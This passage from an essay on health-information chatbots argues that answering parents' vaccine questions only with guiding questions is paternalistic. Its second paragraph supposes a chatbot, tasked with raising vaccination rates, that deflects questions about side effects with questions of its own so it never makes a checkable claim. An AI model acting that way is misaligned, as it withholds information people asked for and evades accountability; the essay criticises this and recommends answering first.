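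The agency might defend withholding answers by arguing that people reason better when they work things out for themselves. Even if that is true, the practice could still be paternalistic. Tsai objected to people who give reasons because they distrust someone's judgment, and withholding reasons through a chatbot can express the same distrust. Unlike a student who enrolls in a logic course, a parent who opens a chat window about a vaccine has not agreed to be treated this way. The weak correlations in Rani and colleagues' study suggest that guiding questions may make people a little less accurate at first, with any benefit coming later. Someone who wants practice may accept that, but a parent with an appointment tomorrow probably would not.

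A chatbot can also use questions to avoid a subject. One instructed to raise the vaccination rate could answer each of a parent's awkward questions about side effects by asking why she is concerned. It would sound patient and interested, but she could never catch it in an error because it would never make a claim, so it would be harder to hold accountable than a chatbot that argues openly.

In most cases, the chatbot can answer the parent's question before asking its own. It can give the parent the figure for fainting and add, "Has your daughter ever fainted at an injection before?" If she has, the chatbot can suggest telling the nurse beforehand.
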